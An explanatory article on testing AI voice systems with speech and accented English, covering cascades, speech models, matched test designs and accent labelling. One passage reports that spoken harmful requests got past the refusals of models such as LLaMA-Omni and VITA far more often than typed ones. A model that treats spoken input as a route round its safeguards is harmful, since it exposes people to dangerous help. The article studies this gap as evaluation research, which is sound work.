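# Testing AI systems with speech and accented English: what spoken benchmarks show that text-only tests miss

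## How a spoken test differs from a written one

A written test of an AI system supplies questions as text and scores the answers, while a spoken test supplies recordings of people talking. In a spoken test, the system must also work out which words the person said before it can use them, and the recording includes the sound of that person's voice, including an accent. Most of the scores that developers publish for language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come from written tests.

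Many people now reach AI systems by voice, sometimes without having chosen to. Some GP surgeries (family doctors' practices) in Britain answer the phone with an AI receptionist called Emma, which takes calls for nearly one million patients, according to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, lists Emma's failure to cope with a Yorkshire accent as the most common complaint. One woman could not get her answers across in four separate calls. Another, in serious pain, hung up after the system kept repeating itself, and the surgery's figures would count her call as answered. People mostly contact the watchdog when something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show how often Emma fails, and many patients, especially younger ones, told the watchdog they preferred Emma to the old queue. But callers with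 no smartphone and no internet at home may have no other way to reach the surgery except walking there.

Elsewhere in South Yorkshire a woman recovering from a stroke could not make Emma understand her and moved to another practice, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Her old surgery has since withdrawn the system. Its developer, QuantumLoopAI, replies that Emma's training covers a wide range of accents and that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. (A stroke changes speech in ways that an accent does not, so a test of accents alone would miss her case.)

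Job applicants, schoolchildren and defendants who never talk to an AI assistant may still depend on software that transcribes their speech. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* lists recorded job interviews, oral reading tests, doctors' notes and US court proceedings among its uses. HireVue, whose tool transcribes and scores interview answers, told Axios that it evaluates candidates only on job-related skills, but this doesn't address how accurate the transcripts are for different speakers. Australian hospitals and GP practices have adopted AI transcription tools that make mistakes, leave things out and sometimes invent text, according to the University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*.

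### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Everyone has one, and it may reflect where a person grew up, their social class or the language they learned first. A dialect is a variety of a language that differs in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. A Scot who says "the car needs washed" is using dialect grammar, which also shows up in writing. If the same Scot reads aloud "How much have I spent in the last sixty days?", the grammar is standard but the accent is still Scottish. Writing doesn't record that accent, so the text of the question is the same whether the speaker comes from Glasgow or Lagos.

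Written tests can reveal a good deal about how AI systems handle dialect. DW's *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an AI assistant at Derby City Council struggled with a radio presenter who used the local words "mardy" (complaining) and "duck" (a term of affection). A written test could have included both words. Written tests can also detect prejudice against dialect speakers. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) summarises research in which models such as GPT-5 and Llama rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German, and *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) cites studies in which language models gave speakers of African American English lower employability scores.

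A test writer can respell words to suggest an accent, as novelists do, but the model then receives unusual spellings and no sound. The result is weak evidence of how the model would handle that accent on the phone.

### One request through a cascade

Suppose a bank customer rings up and asks, "How much have I spent in the last sixty days?" Many voice assistants would handle the call with a cascade, in which speech recognition software (ASR) writes a transcript and a text model answers from that transcript alone. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested cascades on requests of this kind. The team, at the bank NatWest, recorded 90 people asking about spending, budgets and shops, then followed each request from the recording to the instruction the text model produced. The customer's question goes through four steps.

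1. The sound travels to the bank. A phone line strips out part of it, and Haq and colleagues found roughly twice as many word errors on simulated phone audio as on clean recordings. That loss affects every caller. It may cost more where the recognition software already has trouble with a pronunciation.

2. Speech recognition turns the sound into words. An accent does most of its damage here. The software has learned from a large stock of recordings which sounds go with which words, and if that stock is mostly American, a Scottish or Nigerian vowel may match the wrong word. It also favours words that commonly occur together, which often rescues a doubtful sound. It is no help with "sixty" and "sixteen", since both go perfectly well before "days". Haq and colleagues found the systems repeatedly turning 60 into "sixteen" or "six", though they do not tie this error to any one accent, and the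 systems got day counts right between 85.9% and 98.4% of the time.

3. The text model converts the transcript into a tool call, a structured instruction to the bank's own software. In this test the call has five fields: what to measure, the time period, how to group the results, what to filter for and what to compare with. If the transcript reads "sixteen days", the time period is wrong, and the text model has no way to notice, because it never receives the recording. Some damage is easier to repair. A text model can often guess past a misspelt or missing small word, but a plausible wrong number gives it nothing to question.

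4. The bank's software adds up the spending and the assistant reports a total. The customer gets a confident figure for sixteen days.

A worse transcript can do less harm if it makes the request fail obviously, because the customer then knows to try again. When one speaker with a regional British accent asked, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", the transcript read "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the text model made no tool call.

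An accent can also cause trouble when a customer tries again, because they repeat the request in the same voice to the same software. Emma asks callers it cannot understand to spell words out, sometimes in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. This makes sense for safety when the word is a medicine, but Healthwatch Doncaster points out that the callers who have to do it are mostly people with strong local accents and people whose names are uncommon in English.

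### The same request through a speech model

A speech model is a language model that takes audio directly as input. There is no separate transcript, so in principle nothing need be lost between the customer's voice and the answer. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts the possible advantage in terms of information:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between audio and answer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The difference ΔI is the information about the answer that the audio adds to the transcript. It may be large for detecting sarcasm, because the same words can be sincere or sarcastic depending on tone. For the bank question it is close to zero if the transcript is right, but an accent can cause transcription errors. If the recognition software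 writes "sixteen" when the speaker said "sixty", the audio still contains evidence for "sixty" that is missing from the transcript, and a speech model might use it.

It is less clear whether speech models use the information in audio that a transcript leaves out. In these models, a speech encoder first turns the audio into long lists of numbers, which the language model then processes. An accent can cause errors in the encoder, much as it does in speech recognition. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a comparison of speech translation systems, concludes that robustness to accents depends mainly on the encoder. Billa found that the words of the transcript emerged inside the language model, which needed that text information to answer. Ultravox, a speech model in the study, often failed in the same way as a cascade, which transcribed the speech first and passed the text to the same language model.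 In one item, both systems misrecognized "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. The voices were synthetic and the experiment did not compare accents, but an unfamiliar accent could produce the same kind of error.

*NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation for Nigerian languages, found, however, that changing between British and Nigerian accents in English affected cascades considerably more than models that take audio directly. With evidence on both sides, a speech model's design alone is not enough to predict whether it will handle the customer's "sixty" better than a cascade.

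In a cascade, the text model receives a transcript, so the speaker's accent affects the answer mostly through transcription errors. A speech model composes its answer from the audio, so the accent could change the answer even when the model gets every word right. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio models on open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, and found that their answers varied with accent. This might not matter much for a request with one correct answer, such as a total, but it matters a good deal when someone asks for career advice or an employer asks the model to rate a candidate.

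### Three questions for a spoken test

The oldest question is whether the system got the words right. Testers usually answer it with the word error rate (WER), which compares the system's transcript with a reference transcript, the text that they treat as the correct record of what the person said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words that the system substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. The scoring software lines up the two texts so that the total number of errors is as small as possible. Take the bank customer again:

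- Reference: how much have I spent in the last sixty days
- Transcript: how much money have I spent in last sixteen days

The system inserted "money", deleted "the" and substituted "sixteen" for "sixty". The reference has ten words, so the word error rate (WER) is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%. Only the substitution changes the customer's total, but all three errors count equally toward WER.

Software may make more errors on one group's speech because some recordings are hard for anyone to transcribe. Comparing the software with human listeners can test for this. In *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), the accuracy of Apple's Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while expert human transcribers showed no such bias.

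A bank or a surgery cares more about whether the caller got the task done than about whether the transcript was accurate. Haq and colleagues count a request as correct only if all five fields of the tool call are right. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) ran whole customer-service conversations, with simulated callers returning goods or changing flights, and checked mainly whether the company's database ended in the right state. Its results also show why an accurate transcript is not enough. The paper examined 43 failures on tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, even with clean audio. The agent's first serious mistake was one of logic in 13 of them and one of transcription in 10. Across the failures, the most common problem was authentication. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then could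 not go on to the request itself.

A single recording can't show whether a speaker was treated the same as other people. If a candidate scores six out of ten, we can't judge whether that is fair without knowing how the same answer scores in another accent. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports a University of Washington study that made such a comparison. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than they gave American and British speakers, even when all of them read identical words.

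A model's score on a written test is not enough to answer any of the three questions. The test supplies the correct words, so it cannot show whether the system would have recognized them in speech. It does show whether the model can do a task once it has the right words, but the caller's problem may start earlier. Because the test has no speakers, it also cannot show whether the system treats people differently based on their pronunciation.

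*τ-Voice* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 customer-service tasks in text, while voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released in late 2025 and early 2026, completed between 31% and 51% in clean audio with American accents. This gap reflects differences between models as well as the effect of speech (the older GPT-4.1 completed only 54% in text), so it does not measure the effect of speech alone. When Ray and colleagues then gave the callers more varied accents in the retail tasks, the completion rate of xAI's agent fell by 18 percentage points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by 1. They generated the accents with software and call the figures indicative. A company choosing among the three agents could not have seen this difference in written scores, or in a spoken test where every caller sounded American. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) surveyed the evaluations of 16 prominent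 speech recognition models and found that they always included mainstream US English but often left out other varieties.

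## Setting up a comparison that isolates the accent

Suppose a voice assistant scores 90% on a written test and 72% on recordings of callers from Glasgow. The accent may not explain the whole 18-point gap. People phrase questions differently aloud, and some models do worse on any recording than on text. The callers from Glasgow may also have had harder questions.

A matched design deals with that last problem by using the same items throughout. It then changes one thing at a time, so that each change has its own cost. For the bank request, the four conditions might look like this:

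- T, written text: "Total spending, last 60 days?"
- V, a typed version of how a person would say it: "Um, how much have I spent in the last sixty days?"
- S, speech in the comparison accent (the accent against which the test compares the others, usually mainstream US or southern British English): a recording of the words in V.
- A, speech in another accent: the same words again, from a speaker with a Glasgow accent.

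Each letter also stands for the score in that condition. (In Billa's formula, A and T meant audio and transcript. Here they don't.) The total fall then splits into three parts:

T − A = (T − V) + (V − S) + (S − A)

The equation holds for any four scores because V and S cancel out. T − V is the drop in score from spoken wording, and V − S is the drop from receiving those words as sound instead of text. Their sum is the text-speech gap, T − S. The accent gap is S − A.

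Here is the calculation with invented scores:

| Condition | Invented score | Fall from the row above | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, written text | 90 | | |
| V, spoken wording, typed | 86 | 4 | the wording |
| S, comparison accent | 82 | 4 | text became sound |
| A, another accent | 72 | 10 | the accent |

The accent accounts for 10 of the 18 points. A tester who skipped V and S would report the full 18-point loss, nearly twice the accent's effect. Recording only the comparison accent would show an 8-point loss and miss the further loss caused by the accent.

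The comparison accent can also lower the system's score. If the system has some trouble with southern British vowels, that loss is part of V − S. A tester using a comparison accent on which the system scored 78 would find an accent gap of 6 instead of 10, although callers from Glasgow would get the same service. A report of an accent gap therefore needs to name the comparison accent.

The subtraction also doesn't separate the accent from anything else that differs between S and A. If the Glasgow speakers had worse microphones, the 10 points include the effect of the microphones. If the speakers changed the grammar as well as the pronunciation, the 10 points include the effect of dialect, and the tester needs a second V that uses the speakers' wording.

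### Choosing the items

Written tests contain many items that people wouldn't read aloud to a phone. *Preservation of Language Understanding Capabilities in Speech-aware Large Language Models* (2025) introduces C3T, the Cross-modal Capabilities Conservation Test, which checks whether a model keeps its language skills when the input is speech. Its developers started with 154,536 items from a popular collection of written tests and removed those that were too long or had too many symbols to say aloud, which left 2,470 (1.6%). The score for T has to come from those same 2,470 items, because a published score on the full collection would be for a different test.

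Other testers rewrite items instead of dropping them. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) adapted several written tests for voice assistants. They had GPT-4o turn symbols into words, left out mathematics and computer science, kept every recording under 30 seconds and checked the results by hand.

Rewriting the questions can change the score by itself. On one set of 455 multiple-choice questions, a cascade scored 72.5% when it received the questions as text and 81.5% when it transcribed them from speech. Transcription can't add information about the answer, so the layout or wording probably made the difference. A V condition would have shown how much they contributed.

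Items also differ in how much transcription errors affect the answer. Billa compared two cascades that shared a text model, one with a large speech recogniser and the other with a much smaller, less accurate one. Both sorted news stories into topics with 85.0% accuracy, since a few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic. A spoken test made of such items could show no accent gap even if the transcripts of one accent were far worse. "How much have I spent in the last sixty days?" is a better item, because a single wrong word can change the answer.

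C3T also offers an alternative to comparing averages. Its developers used software that clones voices to produce every item in 29 accents. They call an item fair if the model's result is the same for every speaker, and robust if it is fair and also matches the result for text:

- fairness = fair items / all items
- robustness = fair items that match the text result / all items

A model can score well on fairness by getting items wrong for every speaker. Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest fairness score of the four models tested, 83%, but got only 8% of spoken items right. When the developers counted only items that the model got right for at least one speaker, its fairness score fell to 0.2%. Ultravox scored highest on that stricter measure, with 1.6%.

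These last figures overstate the problem, because a single wrong answer among all the recordings makes an item count as unfair, and models make some mistakes at random. A model that got each recording right 95% of the time, regardless of accent, would get all 29 right on only about 23% of items (0.95 to the power of 29). Each accent also had a different cloned voice, so changing the accent always changed the speaker. Still, Ultravox was right on only 58% of recordings of the items it answered correctly for at least one speaker, and a strict definition can't explain that much inconsistency.

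### Using the same underlying model

The text and speech conditions need to use the same underlying model. Developers usually build a speech model by attaching a speech encoder to an existing text model and training the combination on audio. If a tester takes T and V from a stronger text model than the one inside the speech model, V − S will include the difference in reasoning ability, which will look like a problem with speech.

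There are two reasonable ways to get the text score. The tester can type the items into the speech model itself, which isolates the effect of spoken input. If the tester instead uses the original text model, from before its audio training, the comparison also includes any ability the model gained or lost in that training.

VoiceBench tested LLaMA-Omni, an open speech model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on both typed and spoken items. The original Llama scored 81.4 overall on the typed items. LLaMA-Omni scored 74.3 on the same typed items and 37.5 on the spoken ones. Training for speech therefore lowered the score by about 7 points, and receiving speech instead of text lowered it by another 37.

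A cascade built on the same text model helps to explain those 37 points. Chen and colleagues used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, to transcribe speech for Llama 3.1 8B, and this cascade scored 79.1 on the spoken items. So Whisper could recover most of the words, and Llama could answer from them. LLaMA-Omni also uses Whisper's encoder, so it lost its points somewhere in the way it joined that encoder to Llama.

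The same comparison works item by item:

| Text model, correct words | Transcript | Cascade | Speech model | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | key word wrong | wrong | wrong | Both systems misheard |
| right | accurate | right | wrong | The speech model misheard, or reasoned worse from audio |
| wrong | accurate | wrong | wrong | The underlying model can't do the item |
| right | key word wrong | wrong | right | None for the speech model, which recovered what the transcript lost |

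When only the speech model fails, its answer often shows whether it misheard. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors with and without mishearing. A model misheard a question about the language of Brittany and replied that people in Britain speak English. A model asked aloud for the biggest wasp named the tarantula hawk, though it had correctly named the Asian giant hornet when the question was typed. It had plainly understood that the question was about wasps, but something about the audio input made it worse at recalling the fact.

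The text model inside the cascade matters more than one might expect. Billa measured how often a speech model and a cascade gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of items on which the two systems agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a test of everyday reasoning, Ultravox had a κ of 0.65 with a cascade that used a different text model and 0.78 with one that used Ultravox's own text model. The 0.13 gap came from the difference in text models, but it would have looked like an effect of processing audio directly.

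Under what Billa calls the Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis, a speech model and a cascade with the same text model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, if the transcript contains everything needed for an answer. Ultravox came close to this. On the news stories, when it and its matched cascade were both wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so better speech recognition would not have fixed them. For example, both classified a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors involved a damaged transcript, since losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

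Another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, fitted the hypothesis less well. Its κ on the reviews was only 0.54 even with a matched cascade. A cascade is therefore a useful control, but it can't replace testing the speech model itself.

To apply Billa's method to accents, the tester runs the matched cascade on both S and A. Suppose again that the accent gap is 10 points. If the cascade's score also falls by about 10 points, transcription errors are the likely cause. If it falls by 1 point, the words in the accented recordings were recoverable, and the speech model either missed them or used them badly.

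### What spoken wording costs

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) measured T − V without audio. They had a language model rewrite test questions as a person might say them, then gave both versions to five fairly small open models on six tests of arithmetic, coding and knowledge. In one question, Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week, and the model has to work out how many sheets he uses in a month. The conversational version begins "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper" and continues as one long sentence.

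The conversational versions lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Versions in the style of a prepared talk cost about half as much.

Fillers such as "um" and "you know" cause some of this loss. When Hu and colleagues inserted fillers into the original questions and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 2.6 points. But deleting the fillers from the conversational versions did not help. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points without them and 4.6 with them. The rambling structure alone seems to be enough to lower accuracy.

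In one arithmetic problem, a DVD can survive 1,000 plays, and someone has played one DVD 356 times and another 135 times. From the written version, the model worked out the remaining plays for each disc and added them, getting 1,509. In the spoken version, the limit of 1,000 came in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to both discs together, getting 509. Hu and colleagues examined 20 failures of this kind by hand and found no arithmetic errors.

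Writing numbers as words, such as "sixty" for "60", changed accuracy by a point or less on five of the six tests, but lowered it by 5.1 points on coding. The small effect on most tests is convenient for anyone building a spoken test, because speakers have to say numbers as words. It also means that a wrong total in the bank example probably comes from a misheard number rather than from the word "sixty".

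The most harmful rewrite imitated dictation tools that use a language model to tidy up what the speaker said. When Hu and colleagues compressed the conversational questions into concise textbook prose, accuracy fell by 15.3 points on average. Part of that fall came from changes in meaning, since a judge model rated only 73% of the compressed versions as equivalent to the originals. But even among the items that passed this check, the loss was the largest of any rewrite. A tester should therefore write V as people really talk, and check that each item still has the same answer.

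The size of these losses may not carry over to current commercial models, which are far stronger than the ones in the study. The study also involved no human speech. VoiceBench suggests that the effect of fillers depends on the system. Adding "uh" to synthetic speech lowered answer ratings by about 10% on average across six assistants, but by less than 1% for the cascade, perhaps because the recogniser left out the "uh".

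Even without rewriting, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong when Hu and colleagues ran the same written items twice. The changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but a few items that fail only in one accent are weak evidence without repeated runs and a significance test for paired items.

### What sound costs

To measure V − S, Xiang and colleagues trained eight speech models from four text models and tested them on 4,947 VoiceBench items, using the same words in typed and spoken form. On average, the speech models scored 25 points lower on the spoken items than the original text models did on the typed ones. Lost text ability accounted for 8.8 of those points. The other 16.5 were the difference between typed and spoken input to the same speech model, so they estimate V − S, mostly for synthetic voices.

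A small gap is not always good news. Xiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, one that adjusted all of its parameters and a lighter method called LoRA that adjusts a small added set:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Typed score | Spoken score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 53.6 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| LoRA | 71.4 | 49.1 | 22.3 |

The version with the smaller gap was worse at both. Heavy training had damaged its text ability, so its score had less room to drop. The same could happen with accents, so testers should publish all four scores, not only the differences.

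Speech can also weaken a model's refusals. VoiceBench includes 520 harmful requests from a test called AdvBench. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of them when typed and 11.4% when spoken. The refusal rate of VITA, another open speech model, fell from 95.2% to 26.7%. LLaMA-Omni's matched cascade refused 98.1% of the spoken requests, so the safety training in its underlying text model was not the problem.

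These refusal rates are based on stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a model that misheard a request and talked about something else would count as failing to refuse. LLaMA-Omni also did badly on ordinary spoken questions. Its low refusal rate doesn't mean it gave useful help with harmful requests in the other 89% of cases.

Models can be trained to refuse spoken requests nearly as often as typed ones. Seven of the eight models that Xiang and colleagues trained did so, with differences under 4 percentage points. The eighth refused 97.7% of typed requests but only 79.7% of spoken ones. Early in its training, it had refused 97.5% of typed requests and only 11.2% of spoken ones. The team also tested existing models, including one called BLSP, which showed little gap between text and speech because it rarely refused either. It refused 7.9% of typed requests and 8.7% of spoken ones.

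If a model helps a speaker with a strong accent do something harmful, testers should first check how it answers the same request in the comparison accent.

VoiceBench also provides some evidence on the accent gap, using recordings of people from 11 regions asking factual questions. The assistants did about equally well with Australian, British and US speakers, and worse with Indian and Philippine ones. Chen and colleagues found smaller drops in performance when they generated accents with software, and suspect that the synthetic voices were closer to standard English than real speakers' voices are.

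Newer open models have smaller text-speech gaps, at least on easy questions. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, compared speech models with their original text models on six question sets. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni scored an average of 3.1 points lower than its text model. The researchers' own model, which receives a transcript and a summary of how the speaker sounded, scored 0.7 points lower. On spoken mathematics, the gaps grew to 19.7 and 5.0 points. A tester who used only easy questions could therefore conclude that speech barely affects performance.

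The model Kimi-Audio had an average gap of only 3.5 points across the six sets, but on one of them it scored 14.8 points higher from speech than its original text model did from text. Without that set, its average gap would be about 7 points. Hearing a question is unlikely to make it easier, so the gain probably came from the model's extra training, which can affect the gap whenever T comes from the original text model.

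### Current scores on Big Bench Audio

V − S has shrunk quickly on one widely used spoken test, which Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes. The test has 1,000 reasoning questions in 23 synthetic voices, covering logical arguments, walking directions, counting objects and working out who is lying. In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 92% when it read the questions and wrote its answers, 74% when it read the questions and spoke its answers, and 66% when it heard the questions and spoke its answers.

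Most of that 26-point loss came from speaking the answer rather than hearing the question, though the split is rough because the 92% came from a different version of GPT-4o. So the form of the answer has to stay the same across all four conditions. If T uses written answers and S uses spoken ones, the text-speech gap will include the loss from speaking the answer.

By May 2026 StepFun's Step-Audio R1.1 led the voice models with 97.6%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 followed with 97.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live tied on 96.6%. GPT-Realtime-2 reached that score on its high reasoning setting but dropped to 71.8% on minimal reasoning, which gives faster replies. A tester who let a model reason at length over text but not over speech could therefore create a gap of about 25 points even if the audio itself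 made no difference.

Scores have risen again since then. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists StepAudio 3 Realtime at 99.7% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 98.5%. Riley (2026) reports in SiliconANGLE that the Grok model was released on 14 October 2026. The leaderboard changes whenever a new model arrives, so readers who need a current figure will have to check it.

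Scores on Big Bench Audio are so high that the benchmark has little room left to show a gap of any kind. It also gives one score per model and doesn't compare accents. Harder tasks still separate the models. On the same leaderboard, Grok Voice 3.0 completes 71.6% of the tasks in τ-Voice.

Matching the underlying model is becoming more difficult with commercial products. ChatGPT's voice mode passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model in the background, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains, so different models may answer two spoken questions in the same test. The leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 twice, once for each of two reasoning models, with scores of 90.1% and 89.0%. A tester outside the company can at least record which reasoning model and setting each run used, and use the same ones for text.

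### Items whose answer depends on delivery

The four-condition design assumes that the words alone determine the right answer, which isn't always true. If a caller says "everything is fine" while crying, a typed version of the call leaves out the crying. T and V then have a different right answer from S, so subtracting the scores makes no sense.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial voice systems on three situations of this kind, using synthetic voices:

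- An emergency dispatcher calls back after a dropped call. The caller cries but insists that nothing is wrong.
- A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400, which the caller authorises in a frightened voice.
- A recruiter asks for volunteers for a food drive, and the caller agrees sarcastically.

Each situation had a control call with the same opening words in a calm or sincere voice. The systems, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, played the dispatcher, the officer and the recruiter. They followed the caller's words in 59 of the 60 calls where the voice conflicted with them, and every system closed every call with the crying caller. With the control calls included, 119 of 120 decisions followed the words.

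Three of the four systems could detect the emotion. When Bartelds and colleagues played the systems the opening words and asked whether the caller sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these three answered yes much more often for the emotional version than for the control. The fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, could not reliably tell the two versions apart. The failure to act was therefore mostly not caused by an inability to detect the emotion, and a test that only asked the systems to name the emotion would have missed that failure.

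Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped with the bank transfer. Google's system then referred the frightened caller to other staff in all five runs, and the others did so in two to four. The instruction made almost no difference to how the systems handled the crying caller. With only five runs per condition and one script per situation, the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern was the same across all three companies.

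A test of delivery needs its own controls, because words often reveal an emotion. In Billa's test on dialogue from the television series *Friends*, a cascade that received only the transcript identified the emotion 51.8% of the time, while three open speech models with access to the voices scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Bartelds and colleagues gave the words alone to a text model, which never labeled the caller distressed or frightened and chose "sarcastic" in 5 of 20 runs. They also had five human listeners check the synthetic clips. The listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgments of the emotional clips and in 4 of 15 judgments of the controls.

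The systems also relied on the speaker's words when naming accents. An Australian voice read a passage about Italy, and GPT Realtime 2 reported an Italian accent, citing pronunciation features that were not in the recording. Across five accents, it named the right one in at most 1 of 15 runs per speaker, while listeners got 19 of 25 right.

Bartelds and colleagues tested emotion and accent separately. To check whether a bank's system detects fear equally well in Nigerian and American callers, a tester would need each caller to say the same words twice, once calmly and once in fear. For each accent, the tester would take the percentage of frightened calls that the system refers to staff and subtract the percentage of calm calls that it refers. If the difference is 60 points for American callers and 20 for Nigerian callers (both figures are invented), the system misses fear more often in Nigerian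 voices, even if it transcribes every word correctly.

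## Choosing speakers and labelling their accents

A four-condition test needs human speakers for conditions S and A, unless software generates the voices. The testers have to choose those speakers and decide which of them share an accent. Either decision can change the measured accent gap, even when the system stays the same.

### Which people the test stands for

The choice of speakers depends on who will use the system. A GP surgery in Doncaster needs recordings of local people, old and young, and of patients who learned English later in life. A company that sells one voice agent worldwide needs many more accents and will have fewer speakers for each.

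Existing recordings often lack the kinds of speakers a test needs. The speakers in ALLSSTAR, a collection made at Northwestern University in the US, were 18 to 41 years old, with a mean age of 23.5, according to *Connecting the Dots*. A surgery that tested its phone system on these recordings would not find out how well it works for patients in their seventies.

The tester also chooses how many speakers to include from each group. If the mix of speakers matches the mix of users, the average score estimates the overall quality of service, but a small group barely affects it. Suppose a system completes 90% of requests for most callers and 60% for the 5% who have a particular accent. Its average is 88.5%, close to the 90% that most callers get. *Connecting the Dots* makes a similar criticism of the evaluation of Meta's MMS model, whose developers averaged over all of Common Voice, a huge public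 collection of speech in many languages, in which minority English accents are a small part of the English recordings.

It is safer to record similar numbers of people for each accent and publish a separate score for each accent. A tester who also needs an overall average can weight the scores by each accent's share of users.

### Where the speakers come from

Universities are a convenient source of speakers. Zhao, Sonsaat and colleagues (2018) recruited students at Iowa State University for *L2-ARCTIC*, a collection of second-language English. The first ten speakers had scored between 70 and 114 out of 120 on TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions. During recording, a linguist asked them to repeat any sentence in which they stumbled badly or departed from the text. That suits the collection's purpose, research on pronunciation. But people with weaker English also phone banks,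 and their calls include false starts.

The Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice relies on online volunteers who read short texts aloud. Reid and Williams (2023) point out in *Common Voice and Accent Choice* that contributors probably have free time, a suitable device and some technical skill. Many voices are therefore likely to be missing.

A third approach is to use speech that is already online. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *GigaSpeechBench* from YouTube videos, with ten hours of mostly spontaneous speech in each of six English accents, including Scottish and Filipino. They chose recent videos because models are less likely to have been trained on them. However, they inferred the accents from evidence such as channel descriptions, video titles and comments, without asking the speakers. Annotators also discarded segments they found unintelligible. If the annotators were unfamiliar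 with an accent, they may have discarded some of the speech that is hardest for software to process.

### What each kind of label gets wrong

*AccentDB* (2020) gives the example of a Bengali speaker whose accent has softened after many years in the UK. Her accent might be labelled "Indian" based on her country of birth, or "Bengali" based on her first language. She might call it "Indian with a bit of Manchester". A listener in Manchester may hear it as Indian, while a listener in Kolkata hears it as British. The same recording could therefore go in a different group depending on how the accent is labelled.

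Country labels are easy to collect and to match to a market, but one label can cover very different accents. "Indian English" includes speakers of many first languages, and "British" includes speakers from both Glasgow and London. Some labels are even broader, such as the single "African" accent label in the Common Voice data used in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025).

First-language labels have a better basis in phonetics, because the sounds of a first language influence how people pronounce later ones. But people who share a first language still differ widely. The two Spanish speakers in the first release of L2-ARCTIC had TOEFL scores of 70 and 110, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a first language often fails to predict an individual's pronunciation errors. They also note that some of their "Hindi" speakers may have learned another Indian language first. For people who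 grew up speaking English, the label doesn't distinguish accents, since it groups speakers from Glasgow with speakers from Dallas.

A speaker's own description can record a mixture that neither label captures, but it also reflects how the person wants to be seen. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), known as EdAcc, asked speakers to describe their accents and stresses that these labels are "not definitive", because accent is partly a matter of identity.

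Listeners' judgements are useful for studying how other people hear a speaker, but they depend on which accents the listener knows and even on the order of the recordings. A rating of how strong an accent sounds is also a poor measure of how well people understand it. Asking listeners to write down what they heard measures this better. Software can't yet replace listeners. When Bartelds and colleagues asked GPT Realtime 2 to name accents, it was nearly always wrong.

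A tester doesn't have to settle on one method before recording. Weinberger (2015), in *Speech Accent Archive*, lists seven questions that each contributor answers:

- where they were born
- their native language
- any other languages they know
- their age
- the age at which they began to study English
- whether they learned it in class or by living with it
- how long they have lived in an English-speaking country, and which one

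A tester can use these answers and the speaker's own description to build several kinds of label later, but can't recover the answers from a file that records only "Indian".

### The trouble with "accented speech"

Published research is often vague about accent labels. *Speaking of accent* (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024), a paper at the computing fairness conference FAccT, analysed 22 papers from 2022 that discussed accent and speech recognition. None defined accent or dialect. Ten divided speakers by country or region, eight into native and non-native speakers, four by first language and two by race. Some used more than one kind of category, and two gave none.

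Six of the papers described one group as having no accent. Twenty treated one accent as the standard, but only three of those named it. Without that name, a reader who learns that a system loses 10 points on "accented English" can't tell what the comparison accent was. Prinos and colleagues recommend that researchers always name the accent they study, including when it belongs to white, middle-class Americans from the Midwest.

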